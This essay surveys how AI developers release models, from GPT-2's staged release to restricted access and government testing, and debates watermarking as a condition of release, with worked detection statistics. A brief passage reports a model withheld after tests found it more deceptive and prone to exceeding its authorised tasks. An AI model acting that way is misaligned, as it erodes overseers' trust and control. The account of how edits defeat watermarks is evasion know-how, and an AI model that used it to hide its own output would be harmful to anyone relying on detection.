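Much of the early criticism was about publicity. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement on condition that they wait to publish, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, and many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. In tweets reproduced by Packt Hub, the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing science. Another researcher, Mark Riedl, thought that withholding the model made the work look more important while preventing others from reproducing it. An essay carried by Zeus News called GPT-2 good but ordinary research, the kind that any of tens of strong laboratories might produce within a month or two, and questioned what OpenAI had achieved by withholding it.

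Other critics thought OpenAI had not shown that the model was dangerous. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, Hugh Zhang pointed out that the unicorns in the company's showcase story had a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. He argued that none of the published samples was good enough for direct misuse, and that a deceptive technology loses much of its power once people know about it, as happened with photo editing. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

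The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The Cornell results give this side some support, since readers often explained away the errors they noticed. General suspicion also does harm, because people who learn to doubt everything will doubt true reports too.

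Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, was undecided about whether OpenAI should withhold the model. He estimated that copying it would cost around $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. A small organisation might not be able to afford that, but a government trying to influence a foreign election easily could, and he considered such governments the most serious threat. He thought withholding the model would leave the people targeted with less understanding of it and fewer tools to fight it. But he also valued the warning, because security researchers normally give people time to prepare before they publish a flaw, and he didn't want AI researchers to abandon that norm.

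### How much time the delay bought

In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of computing time and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of the standard text datasets tested. The students had never worked on language models before, and they adapted code that the Grover team had published. The release of that code made OpenAI's caution less effective, because anyone could download a model of GPT-2's full size about three months before OpenAI released its own.

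Even so, the first public copy took about six months to appear, longer than the critics had predicted. This was partly because others also held back. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He reported in *Addendum*, a follow-up to his announcement, that his model performed significantly worse than the original. OpenAI's delay therefore depended on the goodwill and limited success of people it did not control. That may work for a while in a small research community but is much less likely to work among companies competing for customers.

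OpenAI mainly replied that it was setting a precedent. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and somebody had to create them if none existed. Other groups had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule so that future developers would have a complete case to learn from. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but the last few months of delay can't have improved security much. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could reproduce the model after OpenAI had described it and released the smaller versions.

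Outsiders' opinions remained mixed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release did little for a model so easy to copy, but that it might encourage others to consider staging future models. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, thought withholding GPT-2 had slowed research on countermeasures more than replication.

### From stages to controlled access

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let approved users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) used GPT-3 as an early example of structured access, in which the developer lets people use a model without giving them the files they would need to copy or change it. Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI had commercial reasons for this arrangement as well as concerns about disinformation.

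Shevlane distinguished two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A company that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around these limits by retraining the model or building their own version. He thought both work much better when the model stays on the developer's computers, because the user has no copy to tamper with.

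He thinks withholding part of a published model is a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the final piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found replacement code online had the complete model, and those who didn't could generate nothing, whether they meant to use it well or badly.

Controlled access also solves a problem OpenAI had with GPT-2, because a developer that runs the model as a service can watch how people use it and respond by blocking an abuser or withdrawing a feature that proves harmful. But controlled access doesn't require the developer to mark or log the output, and the developer can't recall text or pictures that users have already passed on.

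Restricting access, however, gives the company a great deal of power over who may use an important technology. To address this, Shevlane suggested that outside bodies could make the decisions about access, or that governments could regulate those decisions. He also suggested that developers let academics test private models at arm's length, so that outsiders could still learn something about how the models work.

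Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report, later arranged the options for releasing a model on a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The scale runs from a fully closed model, through staged release, a hosted website, a programming interface and downloadable weights, to full openness. Staged release fits this scale awkwardly because it describes a change over time and can end at any of the more open levels.

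Solaiman also cites Stability AI's 2022 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion as a warning. The company first offered it as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the service opened. Solaiman noted that stages had no standard length and that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer that plans for such research also needs security good enough to prevent a leak until the research is finished.

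### Voice Engine

OpenAI combined several of these ideas in its limited release of Voice Engine, a voice-cloning model it described in March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*. The model could imitate a person from a 15-second recording. OpenAI let a small group of partners test it if they had the speaker's explicit consent and told listeners the voice was AI-generated. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. It set no date for a wider release and said it would decide whether and how to offer one after the tests and a public discussion.

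OpenAI also urged organisations such as banks to stop verifying customers by voice. This was a sensible response to the difficulty Shevlane and Dafoe had raised. Nobody can stop people from recognising their relatives by voice, but a bank can replace its login system if it has enough warning. A detector would not have given banks time to do this. However, a delay by one company helps only as long as people can't get the same ability elsewhere.

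Voice Engine also shows that developers can combine restricted access with detection. OpenAI could use the watermark to trace what its partners produced, and keeping the group small limited the damage if the watermark failed. A developer that already restricts access could let its partners try to break the detector before the public launch, which would test it better than the developer could alone.

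### Restricted and withheld models in 2026

By 2026, developers were holding back models over dangers other than fake news, such as misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in those fields. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. With GPT-2, everybody had to wait for the stronger model, whereas Anthropic released both versions at once and varied the access by user.

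This arrangement seems better suited to abilities that experts also need for defence. A security firm has to find flaws in software before criminals do, and a general delay would hold up the firm too. The arrangement depends on how well Anthropic vets applicants and how well Fable's safeguards hold, because both versions have the dangerous abilities. A detector would be of little use here, since someone who uses a model to help with a cyberattack doesn't need to convince anyone that a human wrote the code.

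OpenAI withheld a model altogether that autumn, cancelling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

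The episode is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch because of its own tests. It also shows that staged release can miss deceptive behavior. A smaller or weaker model may not behave deceptively, so watching how people use it would give no warning about the larger one. But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. If it had judged differently, customers would have had no independent result to compare with the company's.

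Governments have begun to take part in such decisions. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

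Government access gives someone outside the company a chance to find problems before launch. OpenAI's partners did this for GPT-2, but only by invitation. The withdrawal in June also shows that a release is much easier to reverse when the developer runs the model itself, since no order could have retrieved GPT-2 from the people who had downloaded it. The weakness is secrecy. The Information reported in early November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose details, so the public cannot tell what standard a model has to meet or whether anyone checks that people will be able to recognise its output.

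### How the approaches compare

A developer can combine all four approaches, which the table below describes separately. A voice model, for example, might need a working watermark to trace fraud, a restricted launch while banks change their procedures, and tests of whether users can prompt it into copying a voice without consent.

| Approach | What must be true before launch | Who checks | Harms it mainly addresses | Can the developer reverse it? |
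|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector first | A reliable tool can recognise the model's output | The developer, or a regulator if the law requires a demonstration | Deception about who or what made something, such as cheating and fake campaigns | It can improve the tool later, but cannot add marks to output already in circulation |
| Staged release | Smaller or weaker versions have not caused serious harm that anyone has noticed | The developer and the research partners it chooses | Misuse that becomes visible only when people use the model | It can delay the next stage, but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded |
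| Restricted access | The developer can control who uses the model and prevent copying | The developer, which vets and monitors users; a regulator could take on part of this | Misuse by particular users, such as voice fraud or cyberattacks | It can withdraw access unless the weights have leaked, but the output remains |
| Pre-release testing | The model passes tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour | The developer, and in some cases a government | Dangers that the testers know to look for | It can cancel the launch; after that, it can withdraw a hosted model but not downloaded weights |

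## The case against making detection a condition of release

Opponents of the condition object to keeping a model from the public until its detector works. Few of them object to detection itself, and OpenAI, for example, builds detection tools. Most opponents were responding to the EU's marking duty, which requires reliability only as far as technically feasible. Their objections therefore apply more strongly to the stricter rule that Knott and colleagues proposed.

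### Whether the technology is ready

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October 2026, explains how the company would watermark text to comply with EU law and calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector at first, because it can miss watermarks and flag text that has none. Under the 2023 proposal, OpenAI would have had to either withhold ChatGPT or give the public a detector that it expects to mislead some people.

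In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models* (2024), the security specialists Gleichauf and Geer urged policymakers to "not make hard-to-reverse choices yet". They thought nobody had specified clearly enough whom a watermark should stop, or how skilled that person is, so nobody could judge whether a watermark was good enough. They also worried that a watermark relies on a single shared secret, so a leak casts doubt on every mark the company has ever made. In ordinary encryption, a leaked key usually exposes only the messages and lesser keys that depend on it. The person checking a text may not know about the leak, because they have to ask the company that holds the secret. Current schemes reduce this risk somewhat, since the method is public and only the key is secret, and a developer could change keys regularly.

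In *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, Lisinska and Castro (2024) argued that the law's technical requirements conflict with one another. Making a watermark harder to remove usually means changing the content more, which can lower its quality. Developers who try different systems to find a reliable one produce marks that other companies' tools can't read. They wanted the EU to apply the watermarking requirement only to kinds of media for which the technology is "provably secure and robust". They quoted an unnamed European Commission official who said lawmakers had expected the technology to mature, and replied that nobody knows whether it will.

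Supporters of the condition can answer that most of the case against it concerns text. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a tool that lets anyone check images, and since July also audio, for signs that OpenAI's models made them. A condition of release could therefore start with images and audio and extend to text later. Young and colleagues recommend a similar approach for policy in general, requiring the methods that are ready and raising the requirements as the methods improve.

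One weakness of waiting for text detection to mature is that companies may have little reason to improve it until somebody requires it. OpenAI developed a text watermark but did not use one until years later, when EU law required it. The two sides also disagree about who should bear the risk in the meantime. Objectors see an unreliable detector as a reason to drop the condition, while supporters see it as a reason to hold back the model.

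### Who suffers from the mistakes

Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, argues that the real problem comes when watermarks "convict people of cheating". In her example, an analyst who isn't a native English speaker spends a week on the research and argument, then asks an AI model to make the prose sound natural. The model may choose every word. A detector would correctly report that AI was involved, but an employer could wrongly conclude that the analyst hadn't done the work.

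Lower error rates would not solve this problem, because the detector has made no error. The problem also affects many people. Bologa cites a British Council estimate that about four people speak English as a second or later language for every native speaker. In 2024, OpenAI raised a related concern that its text watermark could "disproportionately impact some groups", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*.

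If the law requires a detector, people may trust its results too much. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards (2026) fears that platforms will start to treat a watermark, or even a missing one, as presumptive evidence that content is deceptive or unlawful. She cites a UK parliamentary briefing that found no major platform had begun filtering by watermark, but she expects it to happen. She also thinks lawyers will argue in court that a missing watermark supports their client's case, whatever that case is. She compares a watermark to the record of who owns a car, which is useful evidence after an accident but doesn't show who was driving.

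*Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp, 2026) reports another concern, raised by the scholar Räz, that such systems could give AI companies too much power to settle disputes about authorship. A company would in effect be giving evidence in disputes about its own customers.

But schools and employers will judge people's work whether or not developers supply a detector, and without one they must rely on worse tools or on hunches. Bologa herself cites research at the University of Reading in which 94% of exam answers written entirely by AI escaped detection. When cheating is that easy, honest students compete against cheaters, and teachers have reason to suspect everyone. Earp accepts that even imperfect evidence can help someone investigate a possible breach of the rules.

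Legislators could also bar schools and employers from punishing anyone based only on a detector's result. That seems a better response to Bologa's case than having no detector. However, such a rule would bind detector users rather than developers, and the 2023 proposal doesn't include one.

### Harm without deception

A mark shows that AI was involved, but not whether the content is false or harmful, since a chatbot can write an accurate summary and people can lie without its help. Young and colleagues favour signed metadata, but they note that even a valid record of a file's history doesn't prove that what the file shows is true.

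A watermark also doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release could carry an AI signature even if a press officer wrote it and used Claude only to tidy, translate or format it. Two days later, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explained that a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, but that if someone asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, it may make too few changes for a detector to notice. Anthropic accepts that the watermark cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited.

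Earp and three colleagues argue that even a perfect detector would be a poor guide to intellectual contribution. It would flag a scholar who had an original idea and asked a chatbot to phrase it, but pass one who took the idea from a chatbot and wrote it up in their own words.

Detection helps least when the harm doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. Suppose a man makes a fake sexual image of a colleague and posts it, labeled as AI-generated. It humiliates her even though everyone who sees it knows it is fake. She would have been better off if safeguards had stopped the model from making the image, or if the platform had removed it at once. A detector might help her convince a doubtful employer that the image is fake, or show which company's safeguards failed, but only after people have seen it.

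Supporters never claimed that detection would remedy every harm. In their 2024 paper, Knott and colleagues worried that AI lets people hand over work they didn't produce and may not have read, and that it lets one person publish far more than before. A detector gives evidence about both, whether or not the content is true. EU law also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, though Edwards notes that a developer can still mark edited text.

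This reply supports detection as one requirement among several, but it doesn't show that a working detector is enough to make a model fit for release. An image model with an excellent watermark could still produce fake sexual images, so a regulator would have to test for that separately.

### Certifying genuine material and regulating platforms

Some groups would rather certify authentic content than detect fakes. Knott and colleagues associate this view with the Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, whose work came together in the C2PA standard. Microsoft's researchers built an early system with the same aim, to certify that news reports and videos from a trusted source had reached the public unaltered. Young and colleagues say the standard was only later used to mark AI content.

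Certification is attractive because it relies on honest people, such as news agencies, which have every reason to sign their photographs. Propagandists have every reason to avoid a generator that marks its output, but if readers came to expect a signature on news pictures, the number of generators that don't mark their output would matter much less.

Certification also has problems. Young and colleagues found that an ordinary camera working offline cannot give high-confidence results, because its owner may be able to tamper with the record. They want manufacturers to build secure hardware into the device. Edwards reports that people have already defeated C2PA on some high-end phones. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns of false confidence in content marked as genuine. Viewers might also dismiss real footage that has no certificate, such as a police shooting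 that a witness filmed on an old phone.

Certifying a text doesn't show who composed it, which is what most people want to know. A pupil's signature on an essay shows that the pupil vouches for it, but the teacher already knew that. Certification therefore looks like a poor alternative to detection for schoolwork, though a good one for news photographs.

Another approach is to regulate the platforms where content spreads. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) describes how Meta and YouTube already require people to label AI content, use detection as a backup, and may restrict or remove posts that break the rules. A platform can also see things a developer can't, such as whether a hundred accounts are posting the same message.

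Supporters of the condition also want platforms to have duties, but in addition to the condition rather than in place of it. A platform can't check whether people are labelling honestly unless it can recognise AI content, and the developer is usually best placed to supply the means. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge says in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) that developers will need to work with platforms to make their marks visible to users.

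### Delay and cost

Lisinska and Castro feared that the EU would impose "unreasonable and unworkable obligations" on AI companies. A strict condition of release would be hardest to justify for models that write code or do mathematics. A text watermark needs places where several words would do equally well. Only one answer can correctly follow "2 + 2 =", so Anthropic has nowhere to put the watermark, and code generally has less room for one than prose. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rates were also substantially lower for mathematics than for a subject such as psychology. A rule that required reliable detection of everything a model writes could hold back a useful programming model because of its code, although few people are harmed by not knowing who wrote a line of code.

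A legislator could avoid this problem by limiting the condition to the kinds of output whose origin matters. A developer could also rely on a log of its model's outputs, which works even when the wording can't vary. But two programmers may well write the same short function independently, so a match with the log wouldn't prove that the model wrote it.

Another objection is the cost of detection. Gleichauf and Geer said in 2024 that nobody knew what watermarking would cost, and that readers and publishers would share the cost with developers. They added that breaking a protection often costs less than building it. Much of the expense is the same for companies of any size, which favours large ones. If a detector cost $2 million a year to build, test and run, a company with 100 million users would pay two cents per user, while one with 100,000 users would pay $20.

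Knott and colleagues expected smaller firms to borrow open-source tools, and later events partly support this. Claude's watermark is a version of a method that Google published, and OpenAI plans to release its own technology as open source. Anthropic counts around 190 signatories to the Code of Practice, so the EU's version of the duty has not deterred all smaller companies. But a firm that borrows a watermark would still have to pay for the independent testing and public checking service that a condition of release would add.

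Marking does not seem to require a long delay either. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking the output of new models from the day they launch in the EU. A company that plans for marking during development may lose little time. Satisfying a regulator before each launch could take much longer, depending on how quickly the regulator works.

In an economic model by Wu and colleagues, compulsory labelling leaves creators worse off overall. It also discourages people from making high-quality AI content when AI is very good. People in the model decide whether to use AI and whether to admit it, and the platform catches only some of those who hide their AI use. The result depends on the assumption that audiences value labelled content less. The model's labels are visible to everyone, so a detector that informs only the people who ask would probably have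 a smaller effect.

### The August 2026 dispute over writing quality

When Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text, it applied the change worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit watermarking to Europe. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* reports that many users cancelled their subscriptions and complained on social media. The developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes the watermark.

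The watermark need not make the writing worse, although some critics argued that it must because it influences which words the model chooses. Their argument would hold if the model normally chose the best word, but a language model usually picks at random among several plausible ones. Suppose it gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" a 40% chance. Without a watermark, an ordinary random number decides between them. With one, the software computes the number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Over many sentences the model still chooses "overcast" about 60% of the time, and it never chooses a word it would not otherwise have considered. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is no different for the players, but someone who knows the digits can later work out where the moves came from.

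The best evidence on whether watermarks reduce quality comes from Google, which gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and compared how often those and unwatermarked answers were rated good or bad. Across almost 20 million responses, it found no significant difference. People who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic says its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures. Ratings of everyday chatbot answers may miss changes that would bother a novelist. Still, CEPA's Bologa, who is otherwise critical of watermarks, accepts that they don't reduce quality.

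Two of the Code's co-chairs also rejected the complaint, according to a Euractiv report that Uuk summarises. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor at the University of Sheffield, said quality suffers only in very short texts. The threshold, discussed with the major developers, is 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Dino Pedreschi, who also helped to write the 2023 proposal, agreed with her. Neither is a neutral judge of the Code, but the evidence seems to support them.

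The complaint could become stronger under a strict condition of release. EU law lets a company use a light watermark that heavy editing removes. A company that had to prove reliable detection before launch might need a more robust watermark, and the conflict between robustness and quality that Lisinska and Castro described would then matter more.

Other users feared for their reputations, because readers might take a watermark to mean that Claude had done all the work. Sean Goedecke replies that some of the anger comes from people who pass off AI text as their own, and that their discomfort is hardly an argument against detection. His reply doesn't address people who did most of the work themselves and used Claude to polish it. Users who cancelled their subscriptions gain little if every rival must mark its text too.

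### What the disagreement depends on

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how many false accusations are acceptable to catch more cheats. But much of it depends on facts that also matter to those who favour staged release.

One objection is that detectors may not be reliable for every kind of content. If they work well for images and badly for text, a condition that covers only images makes more sense than a general one or none. A detector also does little for a reader if most misleading content comes from models it can't recognise. Gleichauf and Geer pointed out that nobody can force hostile states, or developers of open models outside any jurisdiction, to take part. Srinivasan sees detection as one tool among several, which makes partial coverage easier to accept.

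The case for requiring detectors before release depends on companies' incentives. If companies would build good detectors anyway, requiring them adds little except delay. If they wouldn't, staged release has a problem too, because it relies on the same companies to hold back a model when the evidence is bad. A detector that only approved researchers can use doesn't help a teacher, but one that anybody can use also helps people who want to evade it. In mid-August 2026, The Next Web (2026) noted that Anthropic had still not released a detector for Claude's text.

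Finally, outsiders need a way to verify a company's claims. EU law requires marking to be reliable, interoperable, effective and robust, but Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, found it difficult to turn these criteria into measurable tests. Until such tests exist, a regulator can't tell whether a detector meets the condition.

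## Whether a detector can be reliable enough

Knott and colleagues left acceptable error rates for those who interpret the law to set, and they would need to know what developers can achieve. Text is the hardest case because a photograph has millions of pixels in which to hide a signal, while a 150-word answer gives the software only about 200 choices, many with just one sensible outcome.

### How a text watermark works

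A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns to all the tokens in its vocabulary.

With a watermark, random-looking numbers computed from the key and the last few tokens influence or determine the draw of the next token. Anyone with the key can compute the same numbers from the finished text. The detector does this for each token and measures how closely the passage matches the numbers.

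*Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral in December 2026, compares this to replaying coin flips generated from a secret number. An ordinary coin would match a given run of 12 flips only about once in 4,000 attempts. Similarly, no single token shows that a model wrote a passage, but agreement over hundreds of tokens is very unlikely to be luck.

### The green-list scheme

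The easiest scheme to follow comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). At each step, the software uses the key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, which are the same size in this example. It slightly raises the probabilities of the green tokens and then draws a token as usual. The lists change at every step, so no word is always green and a reader notices nothing odd. A person writing without the key will pick green tokens about half the time, while the watermarked model will pick them more often.

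The detector counts the green tokens. If g of the T tokens in a passage are green, the score is

z = (g − 0.5T) / √(0.25T)

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number normally varies by chance. Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green. Chance would give 100, and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one human passage in 50,000 would score that high.

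If an editor who doesn't know the lists replaces 20 tokens spread throughout the passage, each new token has an even chance of being green. So does the token after it, because its green list depended on the token that was replaced. With 40 tokens now at chance, the expected number of green tokens drops to 124 and z drops to 3.4. If the editor replaces 50 tokens, 100 are at chance, leaving 115 green tokens and a z of 2.1. About one human passage in 60 would score that high. A detector set to flag 1% of human passages requires a z of about 2.3, so it would miss the edited passage more often than not.

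A longer passage can make up for a weaker signal. If 65% of the tokens are green, 50 tokens give a z-score of only 2.1, but 400 tokens give 6.0.

The green-list scheme makes the model use some words more often than it otherwise would. Favoring those words more strongly makes the text easier to detect but less natural.

### Schemes that preserve the model's probabilities

In 2022, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist working there, devised a scheme that avoids this drawback. It replaces some of the model's randomness with the output of a keyed function, as he describes in *Theory and AI Alignment*.

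The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. In the earlier example, the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" a 40% chance. If R is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey", then "overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.32, and "grey" scores 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.41, so the software writes "grey". Across many contexts, the formula still selects "overcast" exactly 60% of the time.

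The chosen token tends to have a high R, and the detector looks for that. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, scores each token as −ln(1 − R). Human text averages 1 per token. When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, the chosen one averages 1.5, so a passage of 200 such choices would score about 300, compared with 200 for human text, a gap of seven standard deviations. When only one token is possible, the average stays at 1, and the detector could not distinguish a passage of 200 such tokens from human text. Ordinary prose falls between these extremes, while a calculation or a list of dates is closer to the case where only one token is possible.

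A drawback of Aaronson's scheme is that customers who repeat a question get the same answer, because the key and the preceding tokens determine each choice the software makes. Later schemes try to restore variety without losing the signal.

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, chooses each token through a tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the method. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. It uses the key to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, then compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. The winners are paired again and given new scores, and this repeats until one token is left.

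When the software draws two candidates from "overcast" and "grey" for a single match, it draws the same word twice 52% of the time, and the key makes no difference. In the other 48% of cases, the winner has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time instead of half. This raises the average score of the chosen word from 0.5 to 0.62, which is the signal the detector looks for, and each further round adds some evidence. The detector needs the key but not the model, so checking text takes little computation.

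In Google's live test on Gemini, the ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers differed by only hundredths of a percentage point. But the test did not measure how often the detector recognises answers after somebody has edited and posted them elsewhere.

OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, limits how much a key can reduce the randomness of the model's word choices. Its lead author, Xiang Li, explained the idea in an interview for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in China Science Daily. Suppose the model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average over all keys is still 50%, but each key creates a bias that a detector can find. Both words remain possible, so answers still vary.

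The drawback of that variety is that edited textGrain output is harder to recognise than output marked with Aaronson's scheme, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) proved in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) still carries the watermark after editing. They measure the model's freedom at each step as 1 minus the probability of its most likely token, and write this as n^(−q). For very long texts, textGrain can be detected only if p + q is below 1/2, whereas Aaronson's scheme needs only 2p + q below 1.

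For example, in a 10,000-token text where the model's most likely token always had a 90% probability (so q is 1/4), these formulas imply that a textGrain detector needs more than about 10% of the tokens to keep their mark, while a detector for Aaronson's scheme needs about 3%. The formulas ignore constant factors, so this comparison is rough and doesn't predict results for any real essay. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to a detail of how OpenAI built textGrain, and give an example of a scheme that preserves as much variety without that loss. OpenAI may therefore be able to recover some of the lost signal.

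### The detection rates companies report

OpenAI tested textGrain with a threshold meant to flag about one unmarked passage in 100, a false positive rate of 1%. The table combines the psychology results Rijo reports with the editing test 樊 describes.

| Text | Share of marked passages detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens of psychology, unedited | About 80% |
| 400 tokens of psychology, unedited | About 95% |
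| 400 tokens in the editing test, before any changes | 92% |
| The same after replacing 10% of words with synonyms | 66% |
| The same after replacing 25% | 17% |

The fall is steep because each edit can affect several tokens. Suppose a scheme uses the four preceding tokens to choose the next one. A token then keeps its evidence only if it and the four before it are unchanged. If an editor changes 10% of the tokens at random, about 59% still carry evidence (0.9^5). If the editor changes 25%, only about 24% do (0.75^5), while the random variation is as large as before.

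Replacing a quarter of a 300-word passage by hand means changing 75 words, which is more effort than many pupils will make. Software can do it in seconds. Li therefore sees textGrain as a tool against people who paste output unchanged, and expects it to do little against careful rewriting.

In Meta's tests, Sander and colleagues generated everyday explanations with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, and allowed a false positive rate of only 0.1%. They could detect textGrain in 89% of 200-token answers, compared with OpenAI's own figure of 80% at a false positive rate of 1%. The two companies used different models, subjects and settings, and a watermark is easier to detect in text from a model that varies its wording more. A detection rate therefore means little unless the company also states what text it tested.

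Qin, Tu and colleagues found the same dependence in *EntroBench*, which compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks. The methods performed inconsistently across tasks that allowed different amounts of freedom in word choice. A company that tests a watermark only on essays could report excellent results for a model that people mostly use to write code.

Detection also depends on how a company runs its model. In speculative decoding, a method for speeding up models, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. The replacements, which made up about a third of the text in Meta's experiments, may carry a weaker watermark or none. The table shows how many 200-token answers were detectable with and without speculative decoding, again at a 0.1% false positive rate.

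| Watermark | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

OpenAI has its own method for combining textGrain with speculative decoding. In Meta's test, the method raised the detection rate from 67% to 84%, but the model produced about 5% fewer tokens in each round.

Meta designed both the test and TextSeal2. Two months later, Mistral reported that its own scheme detected 91% to 95% of 256-token answers at the same false positive rate, ahead of the three schemes in the table. Since each company finds its own method best, small differences between the leaders are weak evidence of which is better. The loss under speculative decoding is more believable, because it is large and has a clear cause. A regulator should therefore test the service customers use, with all its speed improvements switched on.

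Outsiders can currently check little of this. Anthropic gave no detection rates when it explained Claude's watermark. Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* why AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys.

### What the rates mean for people whose work is flagged

Suppose a university checks 1,000 passages with a detector that performs as well as OpenAI's did on 200-token psychology passages. If 100 of the passages carry the watermark, the detector finds 80 of them and wrongly flags nine of the other 900. If only ten carry it, the detector finds eight and wrongly flags about ten others. The third and fourth rows below use the results for 400-token passages after a quarter of the words have been changed.

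| Marked passages among 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, unedited | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 10, unedited | 8 | About 10 | 55% |
| 100, heavily edited | 17 | 9 | 35% |
| 10, heavily edited | About 2 | About 10 | 85% |

Editing makes the flags less trustworthy, because it reduces the correct ones and leaves the false alarms as they were.

A stricter threshold helps a great deal. On its own test material, Meta used textGrain to detect 89% of marked passages with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the university matched those rates, the case with ten marked passages would produce about nine correct flags and one false alarm.

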